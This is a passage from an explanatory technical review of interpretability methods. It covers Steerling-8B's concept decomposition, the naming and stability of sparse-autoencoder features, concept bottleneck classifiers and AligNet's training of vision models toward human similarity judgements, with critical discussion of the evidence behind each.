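| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction closes most of the accuracy gap, but only by using the correct classification to set the concept labels. If a review says the food was overpriced but is positive overall, the training target for "overpriced" is zero because the review is positive. The score therefore measures something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review".

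A test on the Yelp reviews is consistent with this. When Sun and colleagues deleted the "overpriced" concept, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price. It may have misclassified the other 21%, or the "overpriced" score may respond to more than complaints about price.

Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts can determine the next word. Sun and colleagues add unnamed units beside the concept layer. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups this arrangement with the side-channel designs for images. Side channels can override changes to the concept scores. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed units, and train the units to keep its predictions no better than guesses.

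The adversarial training made a large difference. The concepts here were just the classes of each dataset, such as four news topics. The researchers set one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then used a classifier to check whether the generated text was on the chosen topic. For news, 85% of the texts were on topic, compared with 52% without the adversarial training. For the 14 DBpedia classes, the figures were 76% and 21%.

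The concept model's text was less fluent on some datasets. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so fluent text usually scores low. On Yelp reviews, the concept model scored 13.0 and an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 6.6, although the concept model did slightly better on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because incoherent text can reach about 500. Each of these models is also limited to one task and uses concepts supplied by an outside language model, as *Concept Layers* (2025) points out.

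### Steerling-8B and its library of concepts

The company Guide Labs tried to remove the first of these limits by building concepts into a general language model from the start of its training. The model, announced in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), has 8 billion weights and trained on 1.35 trillion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Unlike most language models, it learns by filling in hidden tokens rather than always predicting the next one. This training gives it a learned marker for "no information here", which researchers can put in place of a word to see how much that word mattered.

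No existing list of concepts was broad enough for such a model, so Guide Labs built its own list, called Atlas. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it did this.

1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and have the language model Mistral Small 3.1 tag each one with its topic, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million distinct tags.
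2. Group similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discard about 17,000 that don't hang together. Have the same language model name the rest, and merge near-duplicates.
3. Train a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, and run it on all 11 billion passages of the training text.

The final library has 33,732 concepts. They range from "Investing and Capital Markets" to tones of voice, and 38% of them fall under science.

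The labels are noisy. Mistral Small, which had written the original tags and names, again acted as judge, rating how present each concept was from 1 (absent) to 5 (central), with 3 meaning "moderately present". Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, while those assigned by the smaller model, which supplied the training labels, averaged 2.94. People who rated small samples of tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

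Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each concept, the researchers listed the words unusually common in its passages, ranked by P(word | concept) / P(word). Nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the names, and wrote their own names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%.

Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

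| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the language model can name a group of passages at least as well as people can. But the study covers only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library. It also compares the names with the training text, not with Steerling, so it can't show that Steerling's "finance" score responds to finance.

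### How each prediction splits into concepts

An ordinary language model ends with a representation h and computes a score for each possible token y as h · W_y, where W_y is a learned list of weights. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε

The first sum covers the known concepts from Atlas. Each has a learned vector K_i and a score k_i between 0 and 1. The second sum covers 101,196 unknown concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learned itself. The *residual* ε is what remains. To keep explanations short, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

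Multiplying by W_y is linear, so the score of every token splits the same way. Here is an invented example with two known concepts and one unknown.

| Part | Contribution to "shares" | Contribution to "soup" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: finance | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| Known: cooking | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unknown concept | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Residual | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Total score | 2.80 | 0.40 |

Setting "finance" to zero and holding the other parts fixed lowers the score for "shares" by exactly 1.80, to 1.00. Methods that explain a finished model, by contrast, usually have to approximate such effects.

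Training has to make the model use the named part. The labels only show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines its scores k_t for the individual tokens as 1 − Π(1 − k_t). Three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 give the passage a score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.64, and training pushes this score towards the label. A penalty discourages the unknown concepts from repeating what the known ones contain. Training also removes the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model can't rely on it too heavily.

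To limit leakage, the model computes its predictions from the true concept labels early in training. Guide Labs gradually replaces these with the model's own scores, because the labels aren't available when people use the model.

### What the concepts cost

To test whether concepts make a model worse, Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right language models and models like Steerling, each with and without concepts. It concludes that concepts raise the loss by a small amount that stays constant with scale. Curves fitted to the smaller concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the measured value was 2.72.

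The evidence for this conclusion is thinner than the report's "three orders of magnitude" of compute suggests. The target budgets for the small concept models span only about a thirtyfold range, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, and the only point beyond them is Steerling, with about 250 times the largest of these budgets. The trend is also distorted because the concept module makes up 89% of all weights in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. The fitted curves imply that models with concepts will eventually overtake those without, but this more likely reflects uncertainty in the curves than a real advantage.

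The comparison with other developers' models is also hard to interpret. The table includes only base models, which have not been trained further as assistants, and averages their scores over seven benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
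| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling scores about 10% below the other six models' average of 57.8%, but each of them used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Two of the six are older models that Steerling beats, and the other four score 8 to 16 points higher than Steerling. All six are far behind the strongest models of late 2026.

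The gap has several possible causes. Steerling had less compute, and its main training run included little mathematics or code. Hiding too many tokens late in that run also damaged its general knowledge, but Guide Labs found that training on a further 150 billion tokens restored it. The concepts may also have contributed to the gap. Separating these causes would take an 8-billion-weight model trained on the same data without concepts, which the report's comparison does not include.

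Guide Labs ran all of these tests itself, including the measures of interpretability. For one of those measures, Mistral Small rated how well a concept's name fits the tokens whose scores the concept's vector raises most. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, and the smaller models generally improved with more compute. Mistral Small both named the concepts and judged whether Steerling had learned them.

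Steering gave more mixed results. To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs adds that concept's vector to the model's representations in earlier layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs then trained the model on steering in four short phases. The table shows two average ratings over 72 concepts, each from 0 to 2, and a combined score that is low if either rating is low.

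| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly, but prompting the model for it gave better text and about the same combined score. The prompting result comes from the earlier version of the model, so the improved version might do better with prompting too.

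### Whether the split explains the model

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model on concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The same worry applies more generally to training models to score well on measures of interpretability.

The exact split answers the objection, taken literally. Each concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces a token's score, so removing it changes the score by a known amount, which a linear probe does not guarantee.

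The parts always add up to h because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. One could split the last representation of any ordinary language model just as exactly by using thousands of random vectors in place of concepts and letting the residual make up the difference. An exact split therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on each part, which is what matters.

Guide Labs measures this by adding up the absolute contributions of the known part, the unknown part and the residual, then taking the share from the first two. In the example above, the share is 95% for "shares" and 70% for "soup". Steerling's average is 87.6%. This figure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction passes through concepts with names. It can also overstate the role of concepts when the parts cancel. If the known part contributes 10, the unknown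 part −9 and the residual 1, the measure is 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual altogether is a more direct test, but the results are mixed. According to the release post, removing it from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. In an earlier experiment, Guide Labs trained a smaller model without any residual, and it scored only about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 36% for a model with one. The difference may be due to Steerling's larger size or to its training, which included running without the residual.

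A concept may not mean what its name suggests, even if its contribution is large and exact. Guide Labs acknowledges this with the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. Its split would still give the correct effect of changing that score, but the name "sports" would be incomplete.

The split also covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't show why Steerling's 32 earlier layers gave a concept a high score. The model could select the word "shares" for some unrelated reason and raise "finance" because the two usually occur together. Setting "finance" to zero would still lower the score for "shares" by exactly 1.80.

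## Finding features inside a trained model and naming them afterwards

Steerling's unknown concepts have no names yet, and neither do the features of most other trained networks. Researchers can split a network's representations into features and then look for names, whereas most concept bottleneck models start with named concepts.

### Why single neurons are not enough

The simplest approach, naming each neuron (a single number in a layer), is difficult because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* shows one that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so the name "cat" would be wrong whenever it activates for a car. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues discussed polysemantic neurons in *Zoom In* (2020), and such neurons remain a main obstacle to explaining networks neuron by neuron.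 The usual explanation for them is superposition, the overlap between features that may also make networks easier to attack.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that found sub-concepts such as "contains onions", tries to undo this mixing. Researchers train it on representations h from a frozen model. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild h:

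z = ReLU(W_E (h − b) + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the representation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

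In an invented example, two neurons in a layer store three features: "cat" in the direction (0.8, 0.6), "car" in (0.8, −0.6) and "tree" in (−1, 0).

| Photograph | Two neurons | "Cat" | "Car" | "Tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1.6, 1.2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tree | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first neuron has the same value for the cat and the car. The "cat" feature, ReLU(0.625 h₁ + 0.833 h₂), is 2 for the cat and 0 for the others. Multiplying its direction by 2 gives back the cat's original values, (1.6, 1.2). A photograph of a cat beside a tree would have the values (−0.4, 1.2), which this autoencoder would rebuild badly, as (0.2, 0.45). The method works best when few of the stored features occur together.

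The developer also chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of features. A larger dictionary may split one general feature into several specific ones. A general feature can also develop gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how a feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. So no dictionary size is clearly right, and a larger dictionary has more features to name.

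### Giving a feature a name

If the representations come from CLIP, its text encoder can be used to name the features. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) compute CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words. They name each feature with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. This takes little compute, but it can only choose names from the word list. Two features were both named "bridges" until the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon".

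For other networks, a language model that accepts images can suggest a name from examples. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1 the ten images that activate a feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the non-activating images are random, and half closely resemble the activating ones.

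Close matches help test whether a feature's name is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to arch bridges. The name "bridge" would seem accurate when tested on random photographs, because few of them show a bridge. A photograph of a suspension bridge would reveal the error, because the feature would not respond to it.

Researchers score a name by testing whether it predicts when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model each description and asked it to distinguish 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. In a stricter test, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates, and researchers measure the correlation between its predictions and the true values.

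A good score shows that a description fits the feature, but not that the feature is important to how the model works. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 language model that had random weights and had learned nothing. Some of the features still got high scores, perhaps because even a random network responds consistently to particular words.

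### Turning found features into a classifier

De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano use features found inside a trained model to build a concept bottleneck model that imitates an existing image classifier.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's representations. Remove features that are rarely active, as long as this barely affects the classifier's predictions.
2. Have GPT-4.1 name the remaining features without using class names, and merge those whose names mean nearly the same thing.
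3. For each concept, have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images as showing it or not. About half are images that activate the feature.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the original network's representation, then train a sparse linear classifier on the concept scores.

The third step relabels the images instead of using the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck, because a name is only a guess about what a feature responds to. The new concept scores should fit the names better, but they may no longer match the features that the original classifier uses.

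The last step also limits how many concepts contribute to a decision. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, the researchers count the fewest concepts needed to make up 95% of the total contribution. They call the average of these counts the *number of contributing concepts*.

For one photograph of a great grey shrike, the largest contributions were 4.64 for a black mask across the eyes, 1.75 for a gray body with white underparts, 1.60 for white wingbars, 0.30 for a dark cap and 0.23 for black wings on a light gray body. The other 273 concepts added up to zero. If each was close to zero, three concepts cover 94% of the total and four cover 97%, so the count is four.

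An older measure counts the nonzero weights per class instead. With three classes and a limit of five weights each, the model can use at most 15 concepts. The newer measure lets a class have many concepts, such as separate ones for peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, as long as each decision depends on only a few.

### Results against preset concepts

The table compares accuracy when each class score uses about five concepts on average. The skin-lesion accuracies weight all seven lesion types equally because some types are rare.

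| Model | Where its concepts come from | CUB (birds) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | No bottleneck | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| De Santis and colleagues | The network itself | 73.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Bottleneck labelled by an object detector | A language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | A language model | 58.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-name | CLIP | 48.1% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

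The model whose concepts come from the network itself is closest to the original on all three datasets. It uses 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Some of the preset concepts for skin lesions could never have worked. For example, a photograph cannot show whether a lesion is "warm to the touch".

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the concepts come from, because the image labels also came from different sources. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-weight model, accuracy fell to 71.4% on birds, 69.3% on skin lesions and 56.8% on ImageNet, where it was below that of the label-free model. The open model gave vaguer names, so more concepts merged and only 1,768 were left. Good naming and labelling may therefore matter as much as finding the features.

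Even GPT-4.1 makes many mistakes. Its labels matched CUB's human labels 69% of the time when it was given 25 images in a grid and 74% when it was given one image at a time, though the human labels are noisy too. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

The result depends on limiting the number of concepts. The researchers also trained versions of the bird model with meaningless names such as "bird pizza". The real names gave better accuracy when the limit was three to five concepts, but the meaningless ones did about as well at ten or more, much like the random strings in the earlier ImageNet test.

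A user can still correct individual decisions. In one case, the skin-lesion model gave a high score for blue-gray nests, a sign of a common skin cancer, and chose the wrong diagnosis. Setting that score to zero corrected the diagnosis.

### Reusing one set of features for many tasks

De Santis and colleagues look for features in a separate classifier for each task. Rao and colleagues instead train one sparse autoencoder on CLIP, using a general collection of web images, and reuse it unchanged for several tasks, training only a new final linear classifier for each. With one of CLIP's larger encoders, their method reached 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear probe on the full representation and 75.4% for a label-free model on the same encoder.

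That accuracy depends on many small contributions. De Santis and colleagues measured only 60.2% accuracy for a discover-then-name model on the same type of encoder when about five concepts contributed. General features from web images may describe a picture well even if no five of them are enough to identify which of 1,000 classes it belongs to.

A few concepts can be enough for a simpler task. Rao and colleagues trained a model to separate land birds from water birds, using five concepts per class and photographs that showed every bird in its usual surroundings. The model correctly classified 57.5% of water birds on land. Keeping only the concepts about birds raised this to 71.3% and overall accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. A person could therefore use the concepts' names to find and remove much of the model's dependence on backgrounds.

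### AnyBottle: keeping only the features a task needs

A general dictionary contains thousands of features, most of them irrelevant to any one task. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with such a dictionary and adds features to the bottleneck one at a time, using an ordinary classifier on the same encoder as the teacher. Each round has four steps.

1. Predict the teacher's outputs from the features chosen so far, and calculate the errors R that remain.
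2. Take the images with the largest errors and find regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
3. Shortlist the features that are active in those regions.
4. Add the feature with the highest score, ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c lists the feature's strength on every image.

For example, suppose the errors for one class on four images are 2, 2, 0 and −1. A feature with strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 scores 4 / 1.41, or about 2.8. A feature with strength 1 on every image scores 3 / 2 = 1.5, because it doesn't separate the images that the bottleneck gets wrong from the rest.

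The final classifier trains on randomly shortened lists of features, such as only the first 10, so it can stop early when it is confident. The aim resembles that of the Matryoshka models, but the order comes from the teacher's behaviour rather than a preset list. The classifier needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

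| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy compared with teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 (breeds) | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 |
| AG News (topics) | 94 | −0.2 |
| PubMed (roles of sentences in abstracts) | 100 | 0.0 |

The image dictionary had 8,192 features, so most of these bottlenecks are very small by comparison. Skin lesions were the exception, where the researchers first had to adapt the dictionary to the task because a general one left the bottleneck 12.4 points below the teacher's performance. Discover-then-name came closer to its own teacher on this dataset, but used about ten times as many concepts.

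A short list also makes it practical to use a better naming method that would take too much computation for thousands of features. Stammer and colleagues use an automated agent that creates or edits images to test, for instance, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. They recommend that a person also check the names, and nobody has yet verified the agent's names for this method.

Other researchers are improving the dictionaries. idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) describes CFM, a system from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics that assigns named concepts to each small patch of an image, so a user can see where a concept appears.

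### Whether a second run finds the same features

A sparse autoencoder can learn different features depending on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting weights on the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its counterpart in the other autoencoder. With 131,000 features per autoencoder on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. On a smaller model, 42% were shared, and even with nine runs, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the others.

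Some of the missing features had good names. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a naming score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other run was unrelated. A list of well-named features may therefore omit others that are just as easy to name.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears. The table shows part of their comparison between autoencoder types. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the representations that the autoencoder reproduces.

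| Type (active features per word piece) | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty (62) | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU, with learned thresholds (58) | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK (32) | 61.9% | 5.3% | 86.2% |
| TopK (64) | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

These figures look better than 30%, but the dictionary was eight times smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. The most stable type also reproduces the representations least accurately.

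The unstable features tend to matter less. Removing them barely changed GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Descriptions of 39% of the unstable features mentioned word fragments, compared with 11% for stable features. Although individual features differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the representation, so each run seems to divide that part up differently.

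*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies another reason why separate runs find different features. A few extremely large values dominate some representations, and the runs use different features to reconstruct the same dominant component.

More training data helps, but ordinary quality scores don't show how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared short training runs with one on 500 million word pieces. With 5 million, the reconstructions were already nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the long run, rising to 29% with 50 million.

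Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Their method ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. The best single predictor of stability was having close neighbours in the dictionary, although they had expected isolated features to be more stable. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Since 256 is half the number of dimensions in the layer, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the layer's activations equally well at that setting.

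Most of this evidence comes from language models, but dictionaries learned from vision models can be unstable too. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) finds that small changes to the training images can change the dictionary considerably. It improves stability by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real image representations.

A second run could therefore give the user of a classifier built on found features a different list of concepts. De Santis and colleagues report that accuracy varied by about 0.2 points or less over three runs, but all three used the same concept labels. Their autoencoders are fairly small and of the more stable ReLU type, which may help keep the concepts consistent between runs.

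### Choosing between found and preset concepts

Features found inside a trained model help a developer who wants to know what an existing classifier uses, including shortcuts that nobody would put on a list. They are less suitable for building a better classifier, because they can carry over those shortcuts. AnyBottle chooses features that reproduce the teacher's behaviour, so if the teacher identifies water birds by the water, the bottleneck probably will too.

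Preset concepts are useful when experts need to correct a model's decisions in their own terms. A radiologist who wants a score for bone spurs can't rely on an autoencoder to produce one, since the network may never have learned to separate bone spurs from other signs of arthritis. A developer who has labelled x-rays can train the network to detect bone spurs. The list of preset concepts also stays the same when someone retrains the model.

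A feature without a good name is harder to judge because it may be an accident of one training run or something useful that people have no word for. De Santis and colleagues point to the chess program AlphaZero, from which other researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts and taught them to grandmasters. It makes sense to check whether a feature appears in other training runs before trying to understand it.

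A developer could also combine the two approaches by starting with the experts' list, using AnyBottle's selection method to find features that explain the remaining errors, and asking the experts whether each feature is a missing concept or a shortcut.

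## Training a model to copy similarities from people or from another model

Concept bottlenecks and sparse autoencoders both depend on feature names that may be wrong. Another group of methods changes which inputs lie close together in a model's representation, without naming any features. This could fix the problem in the ladybird table, where colour determined which items were neighbours despite a good "animal" feature.

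### How AligNet works

The most developed method of this kind is AligNet (Muttenthaler et al., 2025). It starts from the 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices in THINGS, which cover only 1,854 images, one per kind of object. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful vision models trained directly on so few images quickly overfit and lose much of their earlier ability. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to adjust one model slightly, then uses that model to label far more images than people could.

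1. *Fit a teacher.* The researchers froze SigLIP-So400m, a CLIP-type model, and trained a single linear layer on top of it, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the model's list of 1,152 numbers for an image. Training moves the similarities between images towards people's choices. A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that near neighbours mostly stay near neighbours.
2. *Cluster ImageNet.* They computed the teacher's representations of 1.28 million photographs and sorted these into 500 clusters.
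3. *Generate triplets.* They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how strongly the teacher favoured each possible answer.
4. *Train students.* They fine-tuned other vision models to give the same answers with the same confidence.

The linear layer raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. The paper puts the noise ceiling at 66.7%.

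A person's choice doesn't show how close the decision was. The researchers therefore trained a statistical model called VICE on all the choices. VICE gives each object a position and a margin of uncertainty, and uses these to estimate the probability of each answer to a triplet. The teacher then learned from these probabilities instead of the raw choices.

### One triplet, from similarities to loss

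Lampinen and Greff describe a triplet of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models choose the cat because they focus on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

AligNet measures the similarity S of two images by their dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the lengths. Softmax then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities:

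p(pair) = exp(S_pair / τ) / Σ exp(S / τ)

The sum runs over all three pairs. A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even. It is 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student, a value the researchers found by trial. The similarities in this table are invented.

| Odd one out | Teacher: similarity of the other two | Soft label | Student before: similarity | Probability | Student after: similarity | Probability |
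|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | 2.0 | 0.74 | 50 | 0.21 | 180 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.16 | 150 | 0.58 | 60 | 0.20 |
| Fox | 0.0 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.21 | 20 | 0.13 |

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

loss = Σ p ln(p / q)

It is about 0.6 before training in this example and about 0.01 afterwards. Only the differences between the three similarities matter, so the loss would reach zero if the student's were 200, 50 and 0. The student also learns from the two unlikely answers: the cat is a slightly more plausible odd one out than the fox. (The formula in the journal version has a stray minus sign in front, which would reward disagreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues have it right in their preprint.)

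A second penalty limits how far the student's weights move from their starting values, which helps the student keep its earlier skills. The fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than retraining the models from scratch, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025).

### Results on broad and narrow categories

To test the students, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people, with five answers to each triplet. Broad triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three images from one category, and boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. The table gives the share of triplets on which each model matched the majority answer. It covers five students of the same size that originally learned in different ways, such as from category labels, from captions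 or without any text.

| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 60–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–90% | 93–94% | 89% |

The broad triplets show the largest gains. A bigger image classifier, not shown in the table, went from 35% to 69% on them. The students' uncertainty also became more similar to people's. On broad triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

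The students improved less on the fine triplets, and one of them, DINOv1, didn't improve at all. THINGS has one picture per kind of object, so the teacher's training data included no human comparisons of, say, two dogs. That makes it surprising that most students improved on these triplets. The researchers guess that the human choices supplied the broad structure and SigLIP's own representation supplied the detail.

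### How a model can exceed human agreement

A model can score 69% where people agree 62% of the time because, as in the earlier toy example, it only has to match the majority answer. The 62% is how often each person's answer matched the majority of the other four.

Suppose three people pick the starfish as the odd one out and two pick the cat. If each person is compared with the majority of the other four, those who picked the starfish face a tie and those who picked the cat are outvoted. With ties settled by a coin toss, average agreement is 30%, while a model that answers "starfish" scores 100% against the majority of all five.

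On THINGS, where the target is an individual's choice, none of the students passes the ceiling. The best reaches 62.5%, against 66.7%.

### Results on ordinary vision tasks

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested whether the new arrangement helps with tasks unrelated to similarity judgements. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the model's representation.

With a single labelled image per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The self-supervised model DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet breeds. The four BREEDS benchmarks test a shift in the data, where a probe might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Every student model improved on all four. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and up to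 9.5.

The SigLIP students got slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained less than SigLIP on few-shot tasks and the BREEDS tests, and its results on the ImageNet variants barely changed or got worse. Developers who start from a strong recent encoder will probably see smaller gains than the headline figures.

### How much of this comes from people

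The students learn from both human choices and a strong teacher, SigLIP, so they could have improved just by copying the teacher. The preprint uses controls to separate these effects. In one, students copied a teacher that had not been trained on human judgements. In another, the researchers left each model unchanged and fitted only a linear layer to the THINGS choices. The table shows the results on broad triplets.

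| Model (how it first learned) | Original | Copies unadjusted teacher | Linear layer only | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (category labels) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv1 (images alone) | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP (matching captions) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

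Copying the unadjusted teacher never worked as well as the full method, and it made DINOv2 less human-like. The researchers separately asked people about cases where an AligNet model disagreed with a model trained by an unadjusted teacher. Every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often.

The linear-layer control did about as well as the whole procedure for the two models that had learned from captions, but the plain classifier needed the full retraining. The caption-trained models' representations already contained the information needed to imitate people on broad categories, and it only had to be reweighted, much like multiplying the second number by ten in the ladybird table.

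People's judgements account for most of the students' human likeness, but SigLIP and the way of choosing triplets account for most of their extra accuracy. Most of the one-shot improvement remained when the teacher was not adjusted to match human choices. Adding that adjustment improved accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically reliable effect. Students trained on random triplets did consistently worse, but triplets built from ImageNet's labels worked as well as those built from clusters.

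Training directly on THINGS usually left a model less accurate than it was at the start, and even its agreement with people on THINGS stayed below that of the AligNet version. The problem was that THINGS had too few pictures, though it had enough judgements. Cutting the generated triplets or the ImageNet photographs by up to a factor of 100 kept most of the one-shot benefit. But these tests varied only the machine-labelled data, so they don't show whether far fewer than 4.7 million human choices would have been enough to train the teacher's single linear layer.

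### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Training may not require similarity judgements at all. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) trained image classifiers from scratch on very few, very broad classes.

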